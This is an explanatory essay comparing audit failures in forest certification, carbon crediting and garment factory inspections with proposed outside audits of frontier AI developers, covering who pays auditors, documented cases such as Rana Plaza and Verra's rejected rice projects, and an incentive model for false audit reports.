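# What Certification Audit Failures Teach About Auditing Frontier AI Developers

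## What is being compared, and who pays whom?

In a certification audit, an outside firm compares an organisation's conduct with a written standard and, if the two match, issues a certificate or approval that other people rely on. Buyers of timber, carbon credits and clothing have used these audits for about three decades because they cannot inspect a distant logging concession or sewing floor. In most of these schemes the audited organisation, or auditee, chooses and pays the auditor, and auditors have repeatedly passed operations that later turned out to break the rules. In 2026 the largest developers of artificial intelligence (AI) promised to admit outside auditors, and some US states began to require them. How far the older record applies to these new audits depends on how similar they are in who hires the auditor, what the auditor checks and who bears the consequences if the auditor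 is wrong.

### Types of audit

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, usually through employees with no stake in the department under review. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier. *What Is Auditing?*, a guide from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), also includes audits that a firm carries out on the customer's behalf in this category. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither the organisation being audited nor its customer. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists regulators and certification bodies among the usual third parties. A certification body is a firm that audits against a private standard and issues the certificate. Accreditation is the approval and supervision of such firms by a higher body.

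The label "third-party" is a poor guide to independence. ASQ describes the third-party auditor as "free of any conflict of interest", and ANSI describes it as having no direct relationship with customer or supplier. But a firm that certifies a company for a fee has a relationship with that company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which draws lessons for AI from audit systems in other industries, separates third-party status from independence. It calls oversight internal when the overseer has an employment or contractual tie to the auditee, and external when there is no such tie. A consultant whom a company hires to audit it may therefore count as a third party without counting as external. Not all third-party auditors depend on fees from auditees, since the paper's category includes both public inspections of US nursing homes and private safety checks on children's toys.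 The client-pays audit, in which the auditee both chooses and pays the auditor, is a narrower category and matters most for the comparison with AI.

### The payment chain in three older fields

Forestry has the best-documented chain. Environmental groups, timber businesses and community representatives founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a membership organisation, in 1993. It owns a standard of ten principles for responsible forestry but leaves the auditing to others. *Forest managers*, FSC's guide for applicants, describes the process. The forest company chooses an accredited certification body and applies to it, and the certification body assesses the forest. The company then answers an FSC questionnaire, signs an FSC trademark licence and, once it has approval, may sell its wood as FSC-certified. An audit follows every year.

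Companies seeking certification choose an auditor much as they would make any other purchase. FSC US's *How To Become FSC® Certified* advises applicants to contact "one, or several" certification bodies for an estimate of cost and time, and to sign with the one they prefer. The accountancy group KPMG, whose forestry arm is a certification body, reports that sales of services to clients fund that arm. It estimates the days a project will take, multiplies them by a daily rate and agrees the fee before work begins. Another certifier, Bureau Veritas, collects data from its clients before the audit to calculate the FSC fees.

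Assurance Services International (ASI) accredits and oversees certifiers for FSC. FSC's *General Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025), in force since October 2025, contain some safeguards against shopping for a lenient auditor. For instance, a company must disclose any application or certification with FSC or another forestry scheme in the previous five years. But a certified company may also ask to move its still-valid certificate to a different certifier without starting the process afresh. If ASI withdraws a certifier's accreditation, the certifier's clients have six months to find a new one. A certifier can therefore lose a client fairly easily by displeasing it, but can lose all its clients at once by displeasing ASI. How a certifier weighs these two risks depends heavily on how often ASI withdraws accreditation.

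Passing an audit gives a company access to markets. FSC counts more than 1,800 forest management certificates, covering over 230 million hectares, and tells applicants that the label opens "attractive markets" and protects their reputation. In a text on the World Rainforest Movement's website, one of FSC's founder members calls it a "fatal flaw" that logging companies and certifiers contract directly with each other, and blames this for many unjustified certificates. Coe (2017) defended the existing system in *Can CBs deliver independent audits?*, written for the Rainforest Alliance, which was then a certification body itself. She argued that existing checks, such as a rule that individual auditors must rotate, go a long way towards securing independence, though she saw value in exploring how to reduce conflicts of interest further. Both writers had a position to defend, and reasoning about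 incentives alone cannot settle how much the payment matters.

Carbon projects follow a similar chain with one more decision at the end. A developer, such as a company that protects a forest from clearance or distributes efficient cooking stoves, writes a project document estimating how much carbon dioxide the project will keep out of the air. It then hires an auditor, called a validation and verification body, which first approves the design (validation) and later checks the emission cuts the developer claims to have made (verification). The operator of the carbon standard, such as Verra, which runs the largest voluntary programme, reviews the auditor's report and issues credits in its registry, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The number of tonnes the auditor accepts therefore determines how many credits the developer can sell. Verra also collects a fee on each credit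 it issues. The buyer wants the credit to be sound but has no way to measure the tonne it represents. No party to a contract in this chain immediately loses money when the number of tonnes is too high.

Customers play a larger part in the garment trade. A clothing brand sets a code of conduct on wages, working hours, child labour and building safety, and requires its supplier factories to show that they comply. A social auditor, a firm that checks labour conditions, visits for one or more days to inspect the premises, read the payroll and interview workers. Who pays varies. Some brands commission the audits themselves. These are second-party audits under ASQ's definition, although the trade tends to call them third-party. In many other programmes the brand asks for an audit and the factory hires and pays the auditor, sometimes choosing from a list the brand has approved. Certification against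 SA8000, a private labour standard, works as it does in forestry, with the factory as the certification body's client.

A factory that passes an audit gets orders, or stays eligible for them. The brand protects its name and gains some defence if conditions turn out to be bad. But the brand also wants cheap clothes on time, so having the brand rather than the factory pay the auditor does not give the auditor a client whose interests match the workers'. This matters for AI, where reform proposals often focus on having someone other than the audited company pay the auditor.

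### What "frontier AI auditing" means

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable available. Outside organisations that test these models or examine a developer's safety practices are usually called evaluators. An evaluator acts as an auditor when it reports on whether the developer's claims are true or whether the developer meets a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), the fullest account so far of what such an audit should be, defines it as a job with two parts. Outside auditors rigorously verify what a developer says about the safety and security of its AI, and they assess whether its models and conduct meet the standards that apply. For both parts they need "deep, secure access to non-public information".

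The definition combines verification and evaluation against standards, as the older fields do. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, for example that a company used a stated amount of computing power to train a model. Evaluation against standards resembles a forest certifier's work, but AI auditors have no standard of comparable detail. Brundage and colleagues concede this, and would have auditors use regulations, industry best practice and the developer's own safety policies. A developer audited partly against its own policies is in an easier position than a logging company audited against FSC's ten principles.

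They also want the audit to cover the whole company and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A developer runs many models at once, some of them only inside the company, so an auditor could approve the best-known product and miss a riskier system. FSC had a similar problem when certified companies had less careful affiliates, and it now requires certificate holders to keep their whole corporate group out of illegal logging and human rights violations.

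Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues grade them on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in the conclusion. At AAL-1, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly sending it queries and reading the answers, and takes the company's statements largely on trust. AAL-2 lasts months at least and adds internal documents, staff interviews, a partial view of the model's inner workings and a re-run of some of the company's own tests. At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, with full access to every model and authority to examine any decision. AAL-4 means continuous verification strong enough to catch deliberate deception, with a level of confidence similar to that sought in arms-control treaties. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable, expected AAL-2 to become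 practicable by the middle of the year and judged AAL-4 infeasible for the time being.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 engagement costs \$300,000–\$600,000, an AAL-2 engagement about \$1 million or more, and higher levels several million a year. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to find fraud. A factory visit of a day or two, using records the factory supplies, would probably rank no higher than AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the auditee to pay only from AAL-3 upwards. At the levels developers can buy now, they still allow the developer to pay its auditor, although they urge the field to make progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

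Several of its authors work at organisations that evaluate models for developers, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in seeing the practice grow. They nonetheless write that frontier AI auditing in their full sense does not yet exist, and they count only a handful of recent engagements as early examples of AAL-1.

The table compares the four cases. The entries for AI describe the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues propose or report, and that arrangement is still changing.

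| | Forest certification | Carbon crediting | Garment factory audits | Frontier AI audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditee** | Forest company | Project developer | Factory | AI developer |
| **Auditor** | Certification body | Validation and verification body | Social audit firm | Evaluator, usually a specialist non-profit or a government institute |
| **Payer** | Forest company | Project developer | Factory or brand | Philanthropic donors and developers; the state for government institutes |
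| **Standard** | FSC principles and national standards | Rules and calculation methods of the carbon programme | Brand's code or a private labour standard | Developer's own policies, regulations and emerging best practice |
| **What a pass buys** | Market access and use of the label | Saleable credits | Orders | Potentially customers' trust, government contracts, insurance cover and evidence of reasonable care in court |
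| **Whom a false pass harms** | Forest communities, wildlife, buyers of the wood, law-abiding competitors | The climate, buyers of the credits, people living on project land | Workers | Users, businesses that build on the model, and members of the public who never used it |

In every column, the people with the most to lose from a false pass have no say in choosing the auditor. Workers and forest communities at least know that the factory or the logging company is there. Someone who loses savings to AI-assisted fraud may never learn which model the criminal used, let alone that an auditor had examined it.

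### Where the comparison may break down

Four features of frontier AI could make its audits fail more often than the older ones, or fail differently.

Frontier AI developers are few and powerful. An FSC certifier that loses one client can look for others among the holders of more than 1,800 certificates. Financial auditors often face limits of 10% or 15% on the share of a firm's annual fees that may come from a single client, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that an auditor specializing in frontier AI could stay below them, because there are so few companies. A garment factory is usually weaker than the brand that demands its audit, whereas few customers could make a frontier developer open its files. The small number of developers could also help, since regulators and journalists can watch a handful of companies far more closely than thousands of factories.

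An evaluator can depend on a developer for access as well as money. Campaigners can check a forest certificate without asking the company, because the forest is visible by satellite and to the people who live in it. The most sensitive parts of an AI developer's work are on its own servers, and evaluators currently see them by invitation. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an evaluator that wants to test the next model has reason to keep relations friendly, and this would be true even if the developer paid it nothing.

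Expertise in auditing frontier AI is scarce. Forest auditors must meet FSC's written qualification requirements, and a certifier can train a forester to meet them. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time in late 2025, and many other experts hold shares in the companies that would need auditing.

The last difference is in ground truth, the facts that could later show whether an audit's conclusion was right. The older fields have it to varying degrees. Investigators can count stumps and compare a factory's payroll with what its workers say they earned, but carbon credits depend on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. AI audits share that weakness, and they also deal with events that may be rare and systems that change within weeks. Brundage and colleagues give a sample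 AAL-1 conclusion in which auditors who tested a system for three weeks report no evidence that it can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That statement would still be true if an attacker used the same system for a novel cyberattack a month later.

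## How did audits of forests, carbon projects and factories fail?

Outsiders have sometimes been able to check audits of forests, carbon projects and factories against what was really there, after a factory fire, a strike, or a comparison of a project's paperwork with satellite images. Some of the auditors had looked for a problem and missed it. Others had not been told to look, or dealt with an auditee that hid the evidence. Anyone designing a new audit needs to distinguish these failures, because a longer visit does not help an auditor whose contract omits the hazard, and broadening the contract does not solve the problem of forged payrolls. Many cases involve more than one of these failures, and auditors in the garment trade also describe seeing violations and leaving them out of the report.

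### Deceived auditors

On 20 August 2012 the Italian certification body RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under the labour standard SA8000. On 11 September the factory burned and more than 250 workers died. SA8000 covers health and safety, so the audit's scope included fire precautions. Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in the New York Times article *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* that two inspectors had passed the factory in nine areas, including health and safety.

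A Pakistani federal inquiry found that the Ali Enterprises factory had no fire alarms, that two exits on the second floor were permanently locked, and that an illegally built wooden mezzanine had burned quickly and blocked the stairs. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights network that campaigned for the victims, reports these findings in its chronology, *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*. According to the chronology, RINA had never visited the factory and had subcontracted the audits to a local firm, RI&CA, which inspected in June and July 2012. RI&CA was not accredited by the body that supervises SA8000 certifiers and had a reputation for approving an unusually high share of the Pakistani factories it audited.

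There is good evidence that the factory deceived its inspectors. Survivors said they had to lie to auditors about their working conditions or lose their jobs. Aleem Ahmed, who worked there for five years, said in testimony published by Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers went up only on days when auditors came. A factory can hide a lack of extinguishers this way, and perhaps a locked exit by unlocking it for the visit, but a whole wooden floor is harder to hide. Deception therefore explains part of the failure, but the inspectors also seem to have missed hazards that were in plain view.

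Earlier audits may have made the deception easier. *Factory Fire in Karachi*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reproduces a buyer's statement that an independent firm had audited Ali Enterprises four times "until no fire safety findings were left", most recently in December 2011. Repeated audits can improve a factory, but they also teach its managers what the next inspector will look for.

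RINA stood by its positive report. In March 2013 it wrote that photographs showed emergency exits and evacuation plans, and it later told an Italian government body handling a complaint from victims' groups that it had audited the building according to the rules, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy NCP recommends auditor RINA make a humanitarian gesture to families affected* records. Social Accountability International, which owns the SA8000 standard, took the failure more seriously. It investigated the subcontractor's work, arranged unannounced fire inspections at its other certified factories in Pakistan and suspended new certificates for a time, according to *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan*, a case report by the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal group that worked with the victims' families.

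Auditors routinely visit factories that have been staged for them. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022) draws on interviews with 20 current or former auditors, 23 people from suppliers and brands, and 46 garment workers. Interviewees described factories that coach workers, keep a second set of books and hide children who work there illegally. In many countries, consultants sell this preparation, including invented documents. Announcing audits makes all of this easier. Factories have a commercial motive to do it. A manager in India told the reporter for Type Investigations' *The Factory Oversight Industry Protects Profits, Not People* (2020) that an SA8000 certificate came close to guaranteeing orders.

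Carbon auditors can face deception too. In June 2024 C-Quest Capital, which distributes efficient cooking stoves, disclosed alleged misconduct by its former chief executive, including fraud that had inflated the company's carbon credits. Federal authorities have since brought criminal charges. Verra, which had registered the projects, argues that it is unfair to blame auditors for a developer's alleged fraud. That is reasonable as a judgement on the individual auditors, but it is less comforting to buyers of credits, who rely on audits because sellers might exaggerate.

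### Audits that left the hazard out

The Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, which housed several garment factories, collapsed in 2013. The collapse killed about 1,130 people and injured 2,520, according to Bennett Jones' *Corporate Social Responsibility and the Rana Plaza Class Action* (2017). At least two large audit firms had inspected factories in the building, and their audits failed in different ways.

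Loblaw, a Canadian retailer, got some of its clothing from Rana Plaza, the building in Bangladesh that later collapsed. It hired Bureau Veritas to audit there in 2011 and again in 2012, and both times chose a "basic social audit". These audits covered some aspects of workplace safety but not the building's strength or its compliance with building codes, according to *Das v George Weston*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed the collapse. Loblaw's chairman later acknowledged that workers "were exposed to unacceptable risk". The victims argued in court that Bureau Veritas should have advised Loblaw to have the structure audited too, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Loblaws & Bureau Veritas class action lawsuit (re Rana Plaza collapse, Bangladesh)*.

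An Ontario court dismissed the Rana Plaza class action in July 2017, and the province's Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal in 2018. Conflict of Laws' *Ontario Court Holds Law of Bangladesh Applies to Rana Plaza Collapse Claim* reports that most of the claims had come too late under Bangladeshi law and that the judges found it plain the rest would fail. The appeal court reasoned that Bureau Veritas owed the workers no duty of care because it had never undertaken to inspect the building's structure. This account comes from *Court of Appeal Affirms Decision to Dismiss the Rana Plaza Class Action* by Bennett Jones, the law firm that defended Bureau Veritas, but the court's reasoning is on the public record.

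The narrow contract thus protected the auditor but not the workers. Social audit reports usually go only to whoever paid for them, so a buyer or journalist may learn that a factory "passed" without learning what the audit excluded. Labour campaigners judge Bureau Veritas more harshly than the courts did. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fig Leaf for Fashion* (2019) accuses the firm of overlooking several obvious building violations. Both judgements could be right, because an auditor may miss obvious problems that it had no legal duty to look for.

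TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection firm, had audited another factory in the same building under the auditing programme of amfori BSCI, a business association. Its report did address the structure, and Clean Clothes Campaign quotes it as describing the building as of "good construction quality". That assessment was wrong, and the building's structural failure killed people. Readers had no particular reason to discount the assessment, whatever the auditors had examined before writing it. Clean Clothes Campaign adds that the auditors also missed child labour. It recommends that audit teams include engineers if they are going to assess structural safety, which suggests that such teams often have none.

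Carbon auditors compare a project with a methodology, a set of calculation rules that the operator of the carbon standard has approved. Danny Cullenward, a climate economist and lawyer, told the climate news outlet Drilled that auditors need only check that a project follows these rules, not judge whether its claims make sense. If the rules are weak, he said, the audit is "effectively window dressing". The reporter described an Indian project that claimed to have distributed between 700,000 and 800,000 LED bulbs. Its papers listed about 20 interviews with users, giving only the state for each, and its location file was a map of India. If the rules did not require addresses, an auditor could approve this without breaking them.

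The auditors' trade association defends its members with much the same argument. In reply to academic criticism in 2025, it said that auditors check conformity and that the programme operator is responsible for issuing sound credits. REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reproduces the critics' answer that registries and developers have told buyers for years that audits make sure the savings are real. A buyer who hears both statements could fairly feel misled. The same gap between what an auditor agrees to do and what others say the audit proves appears in the garment cases, and it can arise even when the auditor is honest.

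Failures can be hard to sort by cause. Kariba, a large forest-protection project in Zimbabwe, probably involved some deception, some fault in the rules and some weak auditing. Cynthia Giles, a former enforcement chief at the US Environmental Protection Agency, said in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets* that Kariba received as much as 30 times the credits it deserved, that four auditors approved it and that all four are still auditing. Verra attributes the trouble to a "self-acknowledged bad actor" and says of forest projects generally that its older methodologies needed replacing.

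### Violations that auditors looked for and missed

At the Hansae factory in Vietnam, firms including SGS, Elevate, Bureau Veritas and UL carried out more than 25 audits in 2015. After two strikes, the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour-monitoring organisation, investigated and found wage theft, forced overtime, excessive heat, verbal abuse, refusal of legally required sick leave and the dismissal of pregnant workers. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, the audits had neither detected nor addressed these violations, although brands' codes normally cover pay and hours.

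If each of the 25 audits had only a one-in-ten chance of uncovering the abuses, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would succeed was about 93%. That none did suggests that the chance per audit was far smaller, or that the audits were not independent because inspectors asked similar questions, in the same rooms, of workers who had the same reasons to keep quiet. It's also possible that some auditors noticed the abuses and their clients kept the findings to themselves. In any of these cases, the later audits added little to the first.

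UL, Bureau Veritas and SGS had audited Top Glove, a Malaysian maker of rubber gloves with 40 factories, and programmes including SA8000 and amfori BSCI covered it. Investigators in 2017 and 2018 still uncovered forced labour, debt bondage, excessive overtime, confiscated passports and exorbitant recruitment fees paid by migrant workers. Honest time records should show excessive overtime, but workers may have paid recruitment fees in another country before reaching the factory. Impactt, a firm that itself conducts social audits, told clients and the public that standard methods cannot reliably detect such payments. Auditors may therefore have forced labour on their checklist but no realistic way to find it.

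In 2019, Elevate acknowledged that social audits are "not designed to capture sensitive labor and human rights violations". According to Human Rights Watch, 30% of the workers Elevate surveyed directly in Bangladesh had witnessed or experienced sexual harassment. Elevate's audits there over the same period recorded inhumane treatment, a wider category, at a rate of 0.18%. In India, 28% of surveyed workers reported harassment, while 0.8% of audits detected inhumane treatment.

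These percentages measure different things, since one counts workers and the other counts audits or cases. For India, the mismatch probably makes the auditors look better than they were. If 28% of workers suffer harassment and they are spread over many factories, far more than 28% of factories have at least one victim an auditor could have found. The comparison would be unfair to auditors only if the surveys covered much worse factories than the audits did.

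Factory audits failed partly because they were too short. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients choose on price, so a firm offering a three-day audit loses to one offering half a day. One auditor described an investigation of an Asian manufacturer that took 100 staff days, included interviews away from the workplace and visits to dormitories, and found several thousand undocumented or irregular workers. He said such investigations are rare and usually follow bad publicity or the threat of an American import ban. Human Rights Watch also discusses an academic analysis of 21,041 social audit reports from 2011 to 2017, which found few cases of child labour, forced labour or harassment and suggested that short visits might be the reason.

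Some findings are left out of the audit report. Auditors told Human Rights Watch that clients had asked them to delete findings, or to pass on the serious ones by word of mouth or in a separate email. An audit handled this way informs only the client. Researchers who count violations in audit reports therefore miss the ones that clients persuaded auditors to leave out. The next section covers how much of this pressure comes from the audit fee.

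In other cases the evidence was public. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in Bangladesh that TÜV Rheinland had audited under the amfori BSCI programme. Clean Clothes Campaign says the audit left out a broad range of safety defects, although the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, an inspection scheme that followed Rana Plaza, had already published them. The auditors could have learned of these defects from the Accord's published findings, without having to uncover any deception by managers.

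The clearest carbon example is Verra's rejection, in August 2024, of 37 Chinese projects registered under the standard it operates. The projects were supposed to cut methane by changing how farmers irrigate rice. Verra's reviewers found that developers had overstated the area of their projects and had given too little evidence that farming practice had changed or that the projects needed the money from credits to go ahead. Satellite data supported the findings. By then 25 of the 37 had issued 4.56 million credits. It is hard for anyone to establish whether a project would have happened without credits, but four auditors had also accepted the claims about area, which is not hard to check.

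Verra gave the four auditors 15 days to propose corrections. In March 2025 it found their explanations inadequate and suspended all of them from auditing agriculture and forestry projects. Verra said the suspension of the German firm TÜV Nord Cert covered only projects in China. Verra had also passed the projects itself when it reviewed the audits earlier. Compensation has been slow, with credits for about 4 million tonnes still outstanding in January 2025.

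### What 95 bad carbon projects can show

Giles and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tried to look beyond single scandals. In their paper *Third-Party Auditing Cannot Guarantee Carbon Offset Credibility* (2025), they collected 95 Verra projects in forest protection, rice cultivation and cooking stoves that Verra or peer-reviewed research had already identified as seriously overstating their benefits. Of the 33 auditors then approved by Verra, 21 had passed these projects, through 305 separate audits. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) gives the same result as 64% of the approved auditors "still active as of December 2024".

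Nearly two-thirds of all approved auditors had a part in approving at least one project on the list, but this figure doesn't measure any auditor's error rate. Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) had to correct an early version, which said that two-thirds of the auditors working on these projects had failed to identify the flaws.

Verra objected that Coglianese and Giles had picked projects they "knew overstated credits" out of 2,485 registered ones, then reasoned backwards from them. It added that just four auditors had carried out most of the validations in which reviewers later identified issues, and that these made up less than 4% of all the projects its auditors had validated. In replies reproduced by REDD-Monitor, Coglianese and Giles said they had described the sample as unrepresentative from the start. They wanted to know whether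 many firms were involved in the known failures or only a few bad ones, in which case expelling those firms would solve the problem.

The sample is useful for that limited purpose, though less so than the 64% suggests. If the 95 projects had been assigned at random, one auditor each, among 33 equally busy firms, about 31 firms would have received at least one. Wide involvement is therefore what one would expect if auditors differed little in quality, even if the whole profession were fairly careful and bad projects were rare. The result rules out one or two rogue firms having approved everything, but it is compatible with Verra's claim that four firms approved most of the faulty projects. To decide who is right, one would need to know how many projects each firm audited and how many of those were unsound.

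Verra's figure of 4% has a matching weakness, because it counts every project that nobody has exposed as sound. Other research gives little support for that assumption. According to Mongabay's summary, a review by Probst and colleagues (2024) covered 2,346 projects accounting for a fifth of all credits issued, and estimated that more than 84% of those projects' credits did not represent real reductions. Verra disputes some of the research in this area, particularly a study that found only about a tenth of its forest credits to be genuine. These estimates also don't measure how many audits were bad, since an auditor who applies a lax rule correctly will approve a worthless credit. Probst said that fixing the audits would still leave flawed methodologies.

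Giles gives a reason to expect carbon audits to be especially prone to error. She told Mongabay that in a single audit she had counted more than 100 judgements that helped determine the number of credits. If an auditor accepts the developer's version of each doubtful point, the small concessions add up, though none looks like a failure on its own. Many of the judgements concern what would have happened without the project, so critics cannot easily show later which ones were wrong.

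### Certified loggers

*Deforestation Inc.* (2023), an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), counted more than 340 certified forest-products companies that communities, environmental groups or government agencies had accused of environmental crimes or other wrongdoing since 1998. About 50 of them held a certificate when an authority fined or convicted them. The smaller figure is stronger evidence of audit failure, because an accusation may be false. Even so, a fine for one offence does not prove that an auditor should have found it, and the count covers several competing labels besides that of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC).

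One of the best-documented cases is Holzindustrie Schweighofer, an Austrian timber group whose large sawmills in Romania held FSC certificates. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, accused it in 2015 of buying illegally cut Romanian wood, and the conservation group WWF complained to FSC. The company denied wrongdoing, but FSC's expert panel found clear and convincing evidence against it. FSC put the company on probation and then, in February 2017, cut all ties with it, a sanction FSC calls disassociation.

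Schweighofer's certificates covered chain of custody, the tracking of wood from forest to customer. Auditors of such certificates check a mill's records of what it buys and sells, and usually do not visit the forests that supplied it. As with the Bureau Veritas audits at Rana Plaza, the worst problem therefore lay largely outside the routine inspection. FSC imposed a severe sanction after an undercover investigation and a formal complaint by outsiders, rather than in response to the annual audits.

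Other researchers have compared certified forests with similar uncertified ones, which tests the system as a whole without relying on scandals. In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) matched villages near certified logging concessions in Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, with comparable villages near uncertified ones. They estimated that between 2000 and 2008, FSC certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points, air pollution by 31%, and respiratory infections. However, the certified forests had somewhat more small clearings inside them.

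For *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues put camera traps at 474 places in 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. They photographed mammals more often in the certified concessions, with the largest differences for heavier species and for endangered ones such as forest elephants. But in *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (2018), Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter found no effect of FSC certification on forest loss in Mexico.

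None of these studies shows that the auditors caused the benefit. Companies that seek certification may already have been better managed, and matching removes this difference only as far as researchers can measure it. But the results are hard to explain if certificates never reflect better practices. A certification system can improve behaviour on average and still certify some serious offenders.

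### The audits nobody counted

Almost everything known about failed audits comes from failures that somebody exposed. They come to light through a fire, a strike, a determined reporter or a registry's review of its own files, while an audit that correctly passes a decent factory gets no such attention. Clean Clothes Campaign lists 4,108 factories under SA8000 and 62,564 under amfori BSCI, and each programme has a handful of notorious cases. Dividing those cases by the number of factories would give a failure rate close to zero, but the rate would be meaningless because it leaves out failures that nobody exposed.

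A list of disasters can also understate how often audits fail. Some factories with locked exits never burned, so their audit reports still look correct. Elevate's surveys suggest that unexposed audit failures on harassment far outnumber the exposed ones, but the record doesn't support a similar estimate for structural or fire safety. Factory audits may therefore be quite good at finding missing extinguishers and bad at finding abuse, or mediocre at both, and a list of disasters can't show which.

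Estimating a failure rate would require a random sample of certificates and a second, independent check of each one. Among the cases above, Verra's review of Chinese rice projects came closest, because it covered all 37 projects registered under one methodology. Verra rejected every one. But it had already withdrawn that methodology in March 2023 after a review of its weaknesses, so it had good reason to distrust these projects.

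## How much of the failure comes from who pays the auditor?

The audit fee affects how hard auditors look for violations and whether they report the ones they find. It does not explain the failures in which managers deceived an honest auditor or the contract left out the hazard. Economists have a simple account of the decision to report, and parts of it can be tested with two large datasets, one from polluting plants in India and one from factories that supply multinational brands.

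### When a false report pays

Suppose an auditor knows that a factory has broken the rules. An honest report may cost the auditor the client, who can hire somebody more obliging next year. A false clean report keeps the client but may come to light later. An auditor who cares only about money will be tempted to lie when

r × V > q × L

Here r is the added chance of losing the client after an adverse report, V is the value of future dealings with that client, q is the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and L is what the auditor loses if that happens. This incentive condition compares the expected cost of honesty, on the left, with the expected cost of lying, on the right.

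r includes only the added chance, because clients also leave for other reasons, such as price or a rule that forces them to change auditor. V is smaller than the fees the client will pay, since the auditor has to spend some of them on the work. V would be zero if the auditor could replace any client at once and at no cost, but an auditor spends time finding a client and learning how it operates, and recovers that cost over several years.

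The idea that each client represents its own stream of future income comes from DeAngelo's (1981) article on financial auditors, *Auditor size and audit quality*. She argued that this income gives a client bargaining power, because the client can threaten to take it away. But an auditor that lied could also lose the income from its other clients if they found out. That income therefore works like a security deposit against cheating, and it grows with the number of clients. DeAngelo concluded that large audit firms should be more independent than small ones. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, similarly treats the spreading of fee income over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

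Suppose, for illustration, that r is 0.5, V is \$10,000 and L is \$1 million. Honesty then has an expected cost of \$5,000. If the chance of exposure is 0.2%, a false report has an expected cost of \$2,000, so lying is cheaper. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost of lying rises to \$10,000 and honesty is cheaper. The break-even point is 0.5%, or one exposure for every 200 false reports. An auditor can't reliably tell a 0.2% risk from a 1% risk, so an optimistic guess can lead it to file a false report.

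The same numbers illustrate DeAngelo's point about size. If the \$1 million comes from 100 other clients, each worth \$10,000, who would all leave after a scandal, an auditor with only ten such clients would be risking \$100,000. With a 1% chance of exposure, a false report would have an expected cost of \$1,000, compared with \$5,000 for an honest one.

DeAngelo's argument depends on the other clients leaving a discredited auditor. A company that wants investors to trust its accounts has reason to leave, but a factory that only needs a pass may not. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe the opposite possibility, that an audit firm profits from a reputation for leniency because it attracts clients who want a favourable report. Being exposed could even bring the firm more of them. L is then large only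 if a regulator, an accreditation body, a court or the buyers of the certified product punish the auditor. Punishment in the older audit systems has been uneven. Verra suspended the four auditors of the Chinese rice projects, but the four that approved Kariba were still working, and the Canadian courts found that Bureau Veritas owed the workers at Rana Plaza nothing.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that V matters. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, one agency paid by the rated company and the other by investors. The gap between the two ratings was wider where the agency paid by the rated company plausibly had more business at stake, as the incentive condition predicts.

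The condition leaves out conscience, which keeps many people honest even when lying would be profitable. It also leaves out bribes, which add to the left side, and the money an auditor saves by not doing the work at all. Those savings seem to have been an important part of the problem in Gujarat, the Indian state where Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment.

### An experiment with polluting plants

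Gujarat is a fast-growing industrial state in western India with some of the country's most polluted rivers. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

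The scheme had many of the safeguards that reformers of other audit systems ask for. Each audit team needed a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed a false report could lose its certification and have its reports for other plants declared void, so L was large on paper.

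Regulators, auditors and plants all told Duflo and colleagues before the study that the system produced unreliable information, and the regulator reviewed the audits mostly as a formality. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (roughly \$200–\$300), and plants in the study that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. At these prices, auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements they reported.

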